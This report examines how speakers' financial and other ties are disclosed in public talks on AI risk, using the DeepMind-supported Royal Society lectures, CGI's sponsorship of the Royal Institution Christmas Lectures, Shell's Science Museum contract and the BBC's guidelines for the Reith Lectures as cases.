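# Public talks on AI risk: who checks them and how speakers' conflicts of interest are disclosed

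## Why public talks on AI risk raise questions about interests

Public talks on AI risk are lectures, broadcasts and online videos in which a speaker explains to a general audience what harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do. This includes harms that already occur, such as discrimination by automated systems, and possible ones, up to people losing control of AI systems. Universities, science institutions, broadcasters, charities and United Nations bodies all host such talks. Many of the people who know the subject well enough to give one work for AI companies, advise them, own shares in them or receive research grants from them. Others depend on money from philanthropies and campaign groups with a stake in the debate. A general audience can rarely check what it hears, so it has to rely on the speaker's judgement. Whether it learns what the speaker stands to gain depends largely on whether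 the host usually discloses speakers' interests.

### Conflict of interest, disclosure, management and vetting

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For a lecturer, the primary interest is an accurate account of the subject. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate. The conflict exists whether or not the person gives way to it, so pointing it out does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or loyalty.

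A mechanic who inspects a used car for a buyer has a conflict of interest if the seller pays the mechanic a commission on every sale, however scrupulous the inspection. Telling the buyer about the commission is disclosure. Management of interests goes further, and means that the mechanic either gives up the commission or passes the job to a colleague who has no deal with the seller, which is called recusal. Vetting means that a second mechanic checks the car or the first mechanic's report.

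Sources differ slightly on whether disclosure counts as managing a conflict of interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), a US rule for research under Public Health Service contracts, treats public disclosure as one way to manage a conflict, alongside appointing an independent monitor, changing personnel or selling shares. *Assessing the conflict-of-interest reporting practices in published health technology assessment reports* separates disclosure from management, which it illustrates with recusal, restricted participation and a balance of experts. The distinction is worth keeping for talks, because a host can print the speaker's employer in the programme without changing anything else about the event.

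According to the National Academies chapter, many people who rely on a professional's judgement cannot assess it themselves, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage has happened. This is a reason to consider a lecturer's finances, though speakers sometimes object that people should judge only the lecture. Many judgements are also close calls, where a well-informed person could defend several answers and the audience has to trust the speaker's choice. Forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built fit that description well.

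### The ties a speaker may have

The most obvious tie to an AI company is a salary. Employees who criticise their company's products in public may put their jobs at risk, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that technology companies usually bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements. Employees can also keep shares and share options after they leave. A board member has duties to the company, whether paid or not. Consultancies and research grants are looser ties, though a laboratory that depends on one company's grants may find it hard to do without them. Computing credits, which give free or cheap processing time or access to a company's models, matter more in AI than they would in most fields because much of the research is impossible without them. Other ties include paid travel, funding from a philanthropy that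 holds a view on AI risk, and income from a book on the subject.

Most of these interests already appear on journal disclosure forms. EASE's *Declaration of competing interests*, from the European Association of Science Editors, covers the previous 36 months and includes lecture fees, royalties, travel, stock, gifts of equipment, and paid or unpaid leadership of an advocacy group. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. Its item on competing interests covers free access to computing or models, past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors have to report these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the work.

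Declarations of interest in research papers can be very detailed. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the authors reported one colleague's job at a bank and a public grant that had paid about 70 US dollars for access to models. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a paper about a system for automating research called *The AI Scientist*, declares more substantial ties. Its lead investigator, Jeff Clune, is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and several co-authors work for or advise the company Sakana AI. The University of British Columbia reviewed and approved the arrangements. People who attend a public lecture seldom receive a comparable declaration.

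### Interests can push either way

Companies facing regulation have a reason to play down harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how firms in several industries, including tobacco, hid or muddied evidence about their products, and they expect technology companies to do the same. On this view, a speaker with a stake in an AI company might be inclined to reassure the audience.

Speakers can also profit from alarm. A warning that a product may soon outthink its makers implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which can appeal to investors. Authors selling frightening books and campaigners whose donors give out of fear have a financial interest in frightening people. Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that political and monetary influence behind the AI safety movement has moved attention from harms that people suffer now to threats of extinction. The evidence is a count of 69,290 conference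 papers, in which safety research rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. These figures show a change in research topics, but Silva did not measure funding, so they don't show how much of the change it explains.

Career incentives can push a speaker in the same direction as donations or in the opposite one. In the discussion under O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, the philosopher Victor Kumar argued that professional and social incentives already tilt academic writing on AI ethics towards criticism of the technology. One person may also have conflicting interests. A safety researcher at an AI company has reason to call the danger serious, since it is why the job exists, but also has reason to think well of how the employer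 is handling it.

Funders can influence public talks on AI risk even when every speaker says what they believe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for companies choosing scientists from a varied pool because their views already suit the company, then not interfering with their work. The chosen scientists publish more, rise faster and become the experts whom others consult. A philanthropy that funds only people who share its fears could have the same effect. Checking a speaker's sincerity would not reveal this influence, because it affects who gets to speak.

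### Who could check a talk

Several people and bodies can check a speaker's ties, the content of a talk, or both, but their powers differ considerably.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | State ties aloud or on a slide; decline the invitation | Judges his or her own case |
| The host | Choose the speaker, demand a declaration of interests, read slides beforehand, invite a second speaker | Wants famous names and good relations with them |
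| A funder or sponsor | Make disclosure a condition of the money | May have a stake of its own in what the speaker says |
| A broadcaster or video platform | Edit, label or refuse a recording | Controls only what it carries |
| A regulator | Investigate complaints and penalise those it regulates | Usually acts afterwards, and only within its legal remit |
| A professional society or employer | Write a code of conduct and discipline those who break it | Reaches only its own members or staff |
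| An independent panel | Review ties or slides without a stake in the event | Has only the power that the host gives it, and costs time and money |
| Critics afterwards | Uncover ties and rebut claims in public | Cannot compel an answer, and may not reach the original audience |

Before the event, the host has most of the power because it can withdraw the invitation. A host that can require changes to slides can use that power to remove an error, but also to spare a sponsor embarrassment, and the audience can't tell which it has done. An administrator can check a speaker's ties by reading a list of shareholdings, but judging a claim about what AI systems will be able to do in five years takes an expert, who may well have ties too.

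### Between journal rules and broadcasting rules

A scientist who submits an argument to a medical journal faces fairly complete rules on conflicts of interest. *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, requires authors to report every relationship that might bias their work or appear to. Reviewers tell the editor about their own ties and step aside if these could bias them, and editors with a potential conflict leave the decision to someone else. An author who deliberately omits a tie the disclosure form asks about commits misconduct. But these duties apply only to manuscripts, and a scientist can make the same argument in a public talk without submitting one.

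Rules on research funding go slightly further. The American contract rule lets an institution require disclosure when a researcher presents funded work, but it covers only research that the Public Health Service pays for under contract. A popular lecture on where AI is heading seldom reports on one particular study. The rule also exempts income from lectures sponsored by a university or government body.

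Broadcasting rules bind the broadcaster rather than the speaker, and they apply once a talk becomes a programme. They may not cover the same talk if it is given in a lecture theatre and the host posts a recording on its website.

AI researchers may also have less practice at declaring ties than medical researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, note that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, had not required authors to file a conflict-of-interest statement. Academic journals require one from the same people. O'Connor and Callender say that in biomedicine, disclosing funding became normal even in individual talks.

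### How common industry ties are among AI academics

The best-known attempt to count these ties is now mostly of historical interest. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) read the personal websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded whether each professor had received money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and marked the answer "unknown" if the professor had posted too little information to tell.

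Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52%) had at some time won a grant or award from one of the companies. Including past employment and support during graduate study, the figure was 125 of 148 (84%). Among the 33 professors with at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 (58%) had received direct funding and 32 (97%) had some tie.

The 97% figure leaves out 16 ethics authors whose ties were unknown. If none of them had a tie, the share would fall to 65%, and if all did, it would be 98%. For direct funding across all 267 professors, the same calculation gives a range of 29% to 73%. The figures cover whole careers, so an old student internship counts as much as a current grant, and the paper warns against generalising from four elite departments. The New Statesman (2021) reported that 58% of the surveyed AI ethics faculty were "looking to Big Tech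 for money", but the figure referred to 19 people who had received some at some point.

The list of companies was short, but Mohamed Abdalla said that adding more could only strengthen the result in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020). He also said that the companies were not "evil per se". The paper does not claim that the companies set out to influence academics, or that any given professor's work is biased.

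Later researchers have counted papers instead of professors, which gives much larger samples and lower percentages. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than one in three. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry funding appeared in 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year in the data.

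These results differ largely because of what each team counted. Bosten and Kleinberg's total leaves out professors who have company grants but list only a university address, while Gnewuch and Ruas's leaves out company employees whose papers acknowledge no grant. Gnewuch and Ruas call their funding data a lower bound. They also found public or non-profit funding behind 51% of papers, but that category combines national science agencies with private philanthropies, so it cannot show how much AI research depends on donors worried about AI risk.

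Companies produce a larger share of safety research than of generative AI research as a whole. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits companies with 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and academic institutions with 438, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions. The company share is 37%, compared with 29% for all the generative AI papers in the same count. Companies are less involved in research on language technology in education. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026), a review of that research, counts 188 papers with university authors and 30 with company authors.

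None of these studies looked at public speakers as a group. The nearest evidence on prominent researchers comes from a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, using public records to find the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. It counted joint research, jobs and funding, but only within the three to five years that the journals' rules cover. It found that 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors could have disclosed, but readers could find one in the text of only 20%. Among 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

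Only 21% of the individual authors had industry ties, but those with six or more such articles almost always did. If AI research follows the same pattern, the well-known figures whom hosts like to invite will have more ties than the average academic. The experts on a reviewing panel may too, since 34% of the academic editors in the sample had industry ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues also compared editors' CVs with public records and could trace only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A host who searches the web for a speaker's funding instead of asking the speaker could miss most of it.

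## Lectures sponsored by technology companies at the Royal Society and the Royal Institution

A host that accepts a technology company's support has its own interest in how a talk goes, in addition to any interests the speakers have. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, held its "You and AI" lecture series in 2018 with support from DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. The Royal Institution, a charity that brings scientists and the public together, devoted its 2023 Christmas Lectures to AI, with the IT services company CGI as title partner. Both institutions publicly named the sponsor, but they did not disclose the amount or terms of the sponsorship in their announcements.

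### DeepMind and "You and AI"

In October 2017 the Royal Society (2017) announced that it and DeepMind would "work together to produce" a series of public lectures on AI research and its implications for society. The following April the Royal Society (2018) described the series as "a collaborative effort" that DeepMind "supported", and mentioned a steering group led by Angela McLean, a Fellow of the Society. A co-producer would normally have some say over content, whereas a supporter might only pay. The Society did not say whether the arrangement itself had changed or only the description, and it did not name the steering group's other members.

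The Royal Society (2018) had announced most of the programme by June:

| Date in 2018 | Speaker or host | Subject | Affiliation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Demis Hassabis | History, capabilities and frontiers of AI | Co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind |
| 3 May | Marcus du Sautoy, with a panel | AI in healthcare, science and robotics | Panellists from Microsoft, Apple and academia |
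| 11 June | Cynthia Dwork | Algorithmic fairness | Harvard |
| 17 July | Kate Crawford | Biased data and inequality | None |
| 11 September | Joseph Stiglitz | AI and work | None (described as a Nobel-winning economist) |
| 28 October (Manchester) and 11 December (London) | Jim Al-Khalili and Brian Cox, with panels | Concerns and aspirations for AI | Panellists not yet named |

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the sponsor, DeepMind, gave the opening lecture, which introduced the whole field. The event page for the Royal Society's *You and AI* called him "ideally placed" to give an overview of AI and the future it offers. The words "Supported by DeepMind" appeared at the bottom of the same page. Readers had to connect the two facts themselves, but this was not difficult. In the April announcement, Hassabis explained that DeepMind was supporting the series because the effect of AI would depend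 on the quality of public debate and accountability as well as on algorithms.

After the first two events, the lectures covered subjects less comfortable for the industry. Dwork spoke about how machines learn unfair values from historical data, Crawford about what bias in data sets means for inequality, and Stiglitz about who would benefit from automation. A company that wanted only flattering lectures would probably not have chosen these subjects. But none of the published descriptions mentions DeepMind's own conduct or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. That may reflect what the organisers thought the public worried about in 2018, since McLean's examples of public concern were jobs and accidents with self-driving cars.

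DeepMind's name also appears on the Royal Society's *You and AI* web page, which introduces the recordings, and on the cover of the *You and AI* written summary. Both use the wording "supported by DeepMind", with no mention of Google. People who did not know who owned the laboratory would have had to look elsewhere, for instance in the Royal Society's *Trustees’ report and financial statements* (2019), which thanks "Google Deepmind" for its support. According to the same report, the London event sold out the Barbican with 1,900 people, and the lectures had more than 230,000 views on YouTube.

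The Society's accounts do not show how much DeepMind contributed, because they do not divide sponsorship income between sponsors. That income was £127,000 in the year to March 2019, which covers every event in the series, and nothing the year before. The Society's science book prize carried an investment firm's name in the same year, so some of the money may have had nothing to do with AI. DeepMind could also have contributed more than £127,000, if it paid earlier or the Society recorded the payment under another heading. Some of the support may have been staff time.

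The Royal Society's donor lists give little information about the sponsorship. *Our donors 2017-18* includes Google Ireland, and *Our donors 2019-2020* includes Google Europe, Middle East and Africa, both without an amount or purpose. *Our donors 2018-19*, which covers the year of the lectures, names neither Google nor DeepMind. One possible explanation is that the Society handles corporate sponsorship through a subsidiary company and does not count it as a donation. This can easily mislead outsiders. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a group that campaigns for ethical science, wrote in its *Royal Society progress report* (2021) that the Society did not appear to have corporate patrons or sponsors.

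Outsiders who have not seen the agreement between the Society and DeepMind cannot tell whether the opening lecture was part of the deal, whether DeepMind had a seat on the steering group, or whether it could object to a speaker. The Society also elected Hassabis a Fellow in 2018. It elects Fellows through peer review of their contribution to science, and nothing connects his election with the sponsorship. Still, a national academy is likely to have several ties to an eminent researcher in industry, and a line at the foot of a web page discloses only one of them.

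### CGI and the 2023 Christmas Lectures

The Christmas Lectures began in 1825 and have a far larger audience. The Royal Institution's *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* (2023) puts it at 3 million views a year on the BBC's television and streaming services. The theatre audience in 2023 was all schoolchildren, who are even less able than most adults to judge a speaker's interests.

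That announcement introduced the lecturer, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, but did not mention a sponsor. Wooldridge and his subject had already been chosen when the Royal Institution (2023) announced CGI as title partner for three years, so it is unlikely that CGI chose either, although it and the Royal Institution may have been negotiating for months beforehand. A sponsorship agency, Reg&Co, arranged the partnership. CGI's UK president, Tara McGeehan, said openly that the company wanted, among other things, a larger pool of talent to recruit from and "a platform to engage with schools".

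CGI is an IT consulting company, not an AI laboratory like DeepMind. According to a description on the Royal Institution website, it has more than 90,000 consultants and professionals, who advise organisations on IT and build and run their systems. It has a head of AI, and businesses that want to adopt AI are natural customers for such a company. It therefore probably has an interest in the public feeling comfortable with AI, whichever company's models are most successful.

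The third lecture, "The future of AI: dream or a nightmare?", covered the dangers of AI. According to the Royal Institution's summary, Wooldridge began with a ride in a driverless car and argued that removing human drivers would make streets safer. He then discussed fears about AI, "some justified, others not", including systems that favour people who resemble their creators, false news, and online echo chambers that feed extreme views. He also demonstrated deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people. He suggested that superintelligent AI could help to solve problems such as climate change, but asked whether AI in charge of weapons could accidentally start a war and threaten human survival. He then discussed how people should treat intelligent machines, and asked the audience to consider whether they would kick a robot dog.

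This is a fairly broad account of AI risk for a family audience, and a sponsor's influence is hard to find in it. The summary calls bias a "very real danger" and presents the threat to survival as a question. Some AI researchers would reverse that emphasis and others would leave the question out, so the choice is weak evidence about who paid.

The credits for the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* give an affiliation for each of the lecture's ten guest experts. Eight were at universities, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Kate Devlin of King's College London and Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University. The other two were Paul Newman of Oxa, which makes software for driverless vehicles, and Alisa Patotskaya of Immersive Fox, which makes AI-generated video. Both companies worked on things that the lecture demonstrated. Similarly, in the second lecture, members of DeepMind's AlphaFold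 team joined Wooldridge to talk about their system for predicting protein structures.

Naming a speaker's affiliation is useful but discloses little. The credits do not show whether Newman or Patotskaya founded, part-owned or simply worked for the company named, and they would not show whether any of the academics had grants from AI companies or from philanthropies concerned about AI risk. The biography of Wooldridge in the Royal Institution's *Meet the 2023 Lecturer* lists academic posts, prizes and books, including two popular introductions to AI, but no commercial ties. He may have had none, but readers can't tell, because the biography does not state that he had none or that anyone had asked.

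The Institution named CGI on its summary of the lectures and twice in the text that accompanies the online recording. The Open University's *Watch this year's Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, which advertised the broadcast, did not mention the company. The university supplied an academic consultant, Mike Richards, and co-produced the programmes with the BBC, which has its own rules on outside funding. A production company, Windfall Films, was also involved. With so many organisations involved, a sponsor would have found it difficult to shape the content unnoticed, although viewers may also have had trouble telling who was responsible for it.

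After the lectures, McGeehan wrote on CGI's website that they had helped to address myths about AI, "dispelling fears and fostering a realistic view". The Institution was less reassuring in its own summary, where it treated some of the fears as justified. CGI later published a video in which its head of AI, Russell Goodenough, interviewed Wooldridge about investment, AI safety and what regulation might look like. CGI introduced the interview as "part of our alliance" with the Institution and stated that it was the lectures' title partner, so viewers could see the connection.

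The interview is probably the most revealing part of the case, because in it a company that sells IT services presented a conversation about AI regulation with a scientist whom millions of people associate with the Royal Institution. CGI did not say whether it paid Wooldridge, or whether the partnership agreement entitled it to the lecturer's time. Nothing suggests that he softened his views. But lecturers who know in advance that they will work with the sponsor after the broadcast have a reason to stay on good terms with it, so it would be sensible to disclose the arrangement to the audience of the lectures as well as the audience of the interview.

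CGI has since extended its role as title partner to 2028. When the Royal Institution announced this, its director, Katherine Mathieson, said CGI's team had worked "alongside us as colleagues". That might refer to school workshops or to the lectures. The contract might show which, as well as how much CGI pays and whether it has a right to see scripts.

### The Science Museum's contract with Shell

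One sponsorship contract from a British science institution has become public. Culture Unstained, a group that campaigns against fossil fuel sponsorship, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the oil company Shell's contract to sponsor *Our Future Planet*, a 2021 exhibition about carbon capture at the Science Museum in London. According to the group's briefing, *Science Museum signed Shell “gagging clause” and courted 12 oil companies*, Shell signed the contract on 26 February, about twelve weeks before the exhibition opened.

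Clause 6.7, which Channel 4 News' *Revealed* published, required the museum and its trustees to take reasonable care, throughout the exhibition's term, to avoid any statement, publicity or conduct that could foreseeably end up "discrediting or damaging the goodwill or reputation of the Sponsor". The clause gave Shell no power over the exhibits, but it committed a museum that was informing the public about climate change to being careful about what it said of a large oil company.

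The Museums Association's *SMG under fire for gagging clause in Shell sponsorship deal* (2021) reports the museum's defence. SMG is the Science Museum Group, which runs the museum. A spokesman said the clause was standard, it bound both sides, and the museum had signed it after work on the content had finished. The museum's acting director, Jonathan Newby, denied that the clause had inhibited curators. Shell told Channel 4 News that it fully respected the museum's independence. Culture Unstained replied that the clause would deter staff who wanted to speak openly about Shell.

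The point about timing is sound for the exhibits, because a clause cannot have influenced text that curators had already written. It is weaker for talks, because people go on speaking after a contract is signed. The museum was also running a series of climate talks. Culture Unstained's briefing describes one at which the presenter Samira Ahmed asked the chair of trustees, Mary Archer, about the sponsorship, and Archer defended Shell's business. Archer may well have meant what she said, but while such a clause is in force, the audience cannot know whether a trustee would have been free to answer differently.

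For the same reason, the defence would not apply to a deal like CGI's. The Royal Institution had already chosen the subject of the 2023 lectures when it announced the partnership, but the agreement also covered 2024 and 2025.

A second contract, with the Norwegian oil company Equinor, contained a similar clause. *Science Museum ends sponsorship clauses after 'gagging' allegations* (Civil Society News, 2023) reported that when this came to light, the museum decided to stop putting such clauses in new agreements. The museum blamed misreporting and still maintained that the clauses were normal. Equinor said that it had never asked for one and that the museum had written the contract. If so, the museum had restricted its own speech without pressure from the sponsor, perhaps by copying a standard form.

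There is no evidence that DeepMind's or CGI's agreement contained a clause like this, but it is reasonable to ask because the museum says such wording is standard. An invited lecturer who criticised the sponsor would not breach a similar clause, since the lecturer would not have signed anything. The host might still hesitate to invite that lecturer, advertise the talk or post the recording. People can request the Science Museum's contracts under freedom of information law because it is a public body, but the law does not generally cover independent charities such as the Royal Society and the Royal Institution.

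### The institutions' case and their published policies

Institutions that take sponsorship argue that it lets them reach more people. An open letter supported by the Science Museum Group and quoted in The Art Newspaper (2025) said that business partnerships make cultural organisations' work go further and allow them to take more risks. It added that sponsorship could never replace public funding. At the Royal Institution, the fundraising director, Rich Storton, expected CGI's money to bring in "new and more diverse audiences". The Institution's acknowledgements for 2025 list CGI, two other companies and the public funding body UKRI, and state that their contributions "enable us to produce" the lectures. The recordings of both AI series are now free to watch.

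Without figures, it is difficult to check how much the lectures depend on sponsors. The Royal Society's £127,000 of sponsorship was about 0.1% of its £111.7 million income, and equal to less than 3% of what it spent on education and public engagement. If that sum included DeepMind's contribution, the Society could probably have paid for the lectures itself by spending less on other work. The Royal Institution may depend on its sponsor much more heavily, but it has not said what CGI pays. Institutions sometimes also have motives other than money for seeking sponsors. Culture Unstained's briefing quotes the Science Museum Group's director, Ian Blatchford, as saying in 2019 that he would want oil companies as sponsors even if the museum had lavish public funding.

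The other main argument is that sponsors have no say over content. The Science Museum's *Partnerships that are transforming our museum* says that any company working with the museum must accept that "editorial control sits firmly with the museum". The museum told Civil Society News that every contract it signs states this. Such a term is valuable, but the museum's own statements imply that the same contract can also include a promise to protect the sponsor's reputation.

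The museum's assurance to Civil Society News also referred to "exhibitions and galleries", which leaves out talks and training. Culture Unstained, a campaign group, reports from documents it obtained that BP chaired a research project behind the museum's academy for teachers and could veto its decisions. If the group's reading is correct, the museum could have kept control of every gallery while a sponsor had real power over one of its educational programmes.

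Institutions' published policies mostly cover whose money to accept. The Royal Society's *Gift acceptance policy and process* applies to sponsorships and partnerships as well as gifts. Under it, the Society considers whether accepting the money would break the law, damage its reputation, conflict with its purposes, ethos or ethical policies, or create undue costs. The Society investigates the source of anything above £25,000 and agrees the purpose and any obligations in writing. It says the policy is meant to protect its independence, but the policy contains no rule on who chooses speakers or approves content, and no commitment to publish the terms. If the same procedure applied in 2018, there should be a document that answers most of the questions about DeepMind.

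The Royal Institution publishes less about how it handles sponsors. Its *Corporate support* page offers companies sponsorships, grants and "content partnerships" but doesn't explain what a content partner may decide. The Institution also tells companies there that their money will help build trust in science through "clear, independent and engaging communication". By 2026 its website had a page in the sponsor's own voice, *CGI are title partner Christmas Lectures* (2026), which linked CGI's fiftieth anniversary to the subject of that year's Christmas Lectures, time. The page is clearly CGI's, so it isn't misleading, but it shows that the sponsor gets advertising space as well as a credit.

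Other institutions' policies vary. Royal Museums Greenwich judges a donation or sponsorship only by whether the association could harm its mission. The *Partnerships Charter* of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a charity separate from the Royal Society, comes closer to what an audience would want to know, because it aims to explain how the RSA protects its programmes from vested interests.

The Science Museum has the most detailed test of a sponsor's conduct. It requires companies that extract fossil fuels to reach set scores on an index of climate planning. The Museums Association's *Science Museum ends BP sponsorship after 25 years* (2026) reports that BP still met the standard when its 25-year relationship with the museum ended on 31 August 2026. The museum gave no reason. A comparable index of AI companies might help a host decide whose money to take, but it would not show audiences what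 the company received in return.

Publishing the main terms would do that, and the fee could stay private. The Art Newspaper's *Greta Thunberg wades into Science Museum gagging clause controversy* notes that the fee was blacked out in the released Shell documents, which still showed what the museum had promised. David Allen Green, a lawyer and blogger quoted by the Museums Association, thought it almost certain that the terms would come out eventually, and that the fallout would hurt both parties more than any criticism the clause could have prevented. The Royal Institution could avoid that risk by publishing a page of terms for its agreement with CGI, covering who approves scripts, what the lecturer owes the sponsor, and whether either side has promised not to criticise the other.

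## The BBC's rules on contributors' ties and its editing of the Reith Lectures

The BBC runs the Reith Lectures itself, whereas it shares the work on the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures with several other organisations. Since 1948 it has invited prominent thinkers to give the Reith Lectures, starting with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. It chooses the lecturer, records the lectures in front of an audience, edits them and broadcasts them on Radio 4 and the World Service. Five recent lectures were about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave four in 2021, and the historian Rutger Bregman ended his 2025 series with one. The BBC had to decide what to tell listeners about each lecturer, and it cut part of what Bregman had said.

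### Affiliations and funding

The BBC's Editorial Guidelines apply to everyone who makes its programmes. The current edition took effect on 1 September 2025, replacing one from 2019. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that the BBC had moved its section on impartiality ahead of the one on accuracy. The order of the sections does not establish which principle takes priority if the two conflict.

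Under the guidelines, programme-makers should not presume that contributors from universities, charities and think-tanks are impartial. In a draft put out for consultation in 2024, the BBC told programme-makers that they may therefore need, "when relevant, to give appropriate information about affiliations, funding or particular viewpoints" (quoted in Petley, 2024, *The Real BBC ‘Impartiality Crisis’ Is Its Constant Platforming of Hard Right*). The draft applied the same rule to individual researchers, journalists, scientists and other experts. The mention of viewpoints is useful for talks on AI risk, because some speakers have no financial tie to any company but have long campaigned for or against regulation.

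The wording leaves much to judgement. In practice the programme's producer or editor decides what is relevant, and can ask senior editors or the BBC's editorial policy advisers for help. Medical journals collect a list of ties before anyone considers which matter, whereas a producer starts by asking what the audience needs to know about the guest. The producer's approach saves airtime, but it depends on the producer already knowing about the ties, and the passage Petley quotes doesn't require anyone to ask the contributor about them.

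Petley, a media academic, complains that the BBC gives too much airtime to right-wing think-tanks that are secretive about their donors. His article is an opinion piece about one side of British politics, but producers would have the same difficulty with any group that campaigns about AI and keeps its donors private. They could not name the donors, though the presenter could still tell listeners that the group does not disclose them.

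The draft also covered how hard interviewers should press contributors, which depended on the contributor's power, responsibility and accountability. Interviewers were also to scrutinise campaigners, experts and academics who seek to influence others, presumably including an academic who calls for a new law on AI. An interviewer can ask such a guest who pays for the research. Lectures offer fewer chances to ask, although the Reith format includes questions from the audience.

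Nobody outside the BBC enforces the rule on affiliations. Listeners who think a programme should have mentioned a grant have to complain to the BBC, which judges the complaint against its own guidelines. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, applies a separate Broadcasting Code. In response to a freedom of information request about another BBC programme, Ofcom said it has no involvement in editorial content. It assesses a programme only after the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit has made a final decision on any complaint.

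Ofcom's Code can also allow one-sided lectures. It requires "due" impartiality, which Ofcom defines as impartiality adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters need not give every view equal time, and how much impartiality is due depends partly on what the audience expects and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. Reith Lecture audiences expect to hear one person's argument.

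### Outside money for programmes

The rules are much stricter when somebody pays for the programme itself. The BBC may carry sponsored programmes only if a government minister has approved them. It can accept some other outside money, including from co-producers, the Open University, and non-profit bodies in science, education and the arts, though some of these arrangements must fit its published policy. It may also broadcast an event whose costs other organisations have shared. For example, it televised the 2023 Christmas Lectures, which a charity runs and the company CGI supported.

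The BBC has gone further for its own events. The BBC Trust, its governing body at the time, upheld complaints received in 2007 about commercial sponsorship of the Sports Personality of the Year awards. Prosser (2009), in *BBC Publishes New Guidance Prohibiting Commercial Sponsorship*, reports that the BBC then stopped accepting sponsorship from commercial bodies for its on-air events, apart from some existing contracts. That policy would prevent an AI company from becoming title partner of the Reith Lectures.

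Ofcom's *Section nine* (2024) sets out the conditions on which commercial television channels may take sponsorship. The BBC's television and on-demand video services must also comply with this section, while radio has its own. The broadcaster must keep independent editorial control, and a sponsor must not influence content or scheduling in a way that impairs that control. Credits must identify the sponsor and make clear its connection with the programme, and must not contain advertising messages. News and current affairs programmes cannot have sponsors.

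Ofcom defines current affairs as programmes that explain or analyse current events and issues, including political controversy and current public policy. A televised talk on whether Parliament should regulate AI would probably count as current affairs, and so could not be sponsored. That would rule out a charity campaigning for a pause in AI development as well as an AI company, because the definition of a sponsor includes organisations that want to promote their activities as well as those with something to sell. A talk on how computers learn to recognise faces might not count as current affairs, in which case either organisation could sponsor it in return for a credit.

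Science institutions can freely make some arrangements that would be awkward on television. Ofcom treats a mention of a sponsor during a programme as product placement if it results from the sponsor's deal with the broadcaster or producer. Product placement must not be promotional or unduly prominent. If a channel had produced the Royal Society's 2018 series with DeepMind as sponsor, under a deal that included an opening lecture by DeepMind's chief executive, it would have had to show that the lecture did not promote the company and that the sponsorship had not turned the programme into a vehicle for the company's interests.

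But these rules concern payments for the programme, and most of the ties in this subject are payments to the speaker or the speaker's laboratory. A professor whose research depends on a company's grants can appear in a programme that has no sponsor, and Section Nine doesn't require the channel to mention the grants. If the same company paid for its chatbot to appear in a science documentary, the channel that commissioned it would have to show a product placement logo at the beginning and end, and after every advertising break. The grants could easily be worth more than the placement and have more influence on what viewers hear.

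### Stuart Russell's lectures in 2021

Russell gave his lectures in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. A notice of the series on the entertainment site CultBox, also titled *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, introduced him as a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and founder of its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives*, by the UK's public research funding body, UKRI, gave the same two roles. The centre's announcement, *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), added that he was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen.

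According to CultBox's notice, Russell would argue that the current approach to AI was wrong and that people would lose control over AI systems if it continued. He would propose instead machines that learn what people prefer and defer to it. Global Player's *The Biggest Event in Human History* describes the first lecture and includes a warning by Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking, an earlier Reith lecturer. They said that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last".

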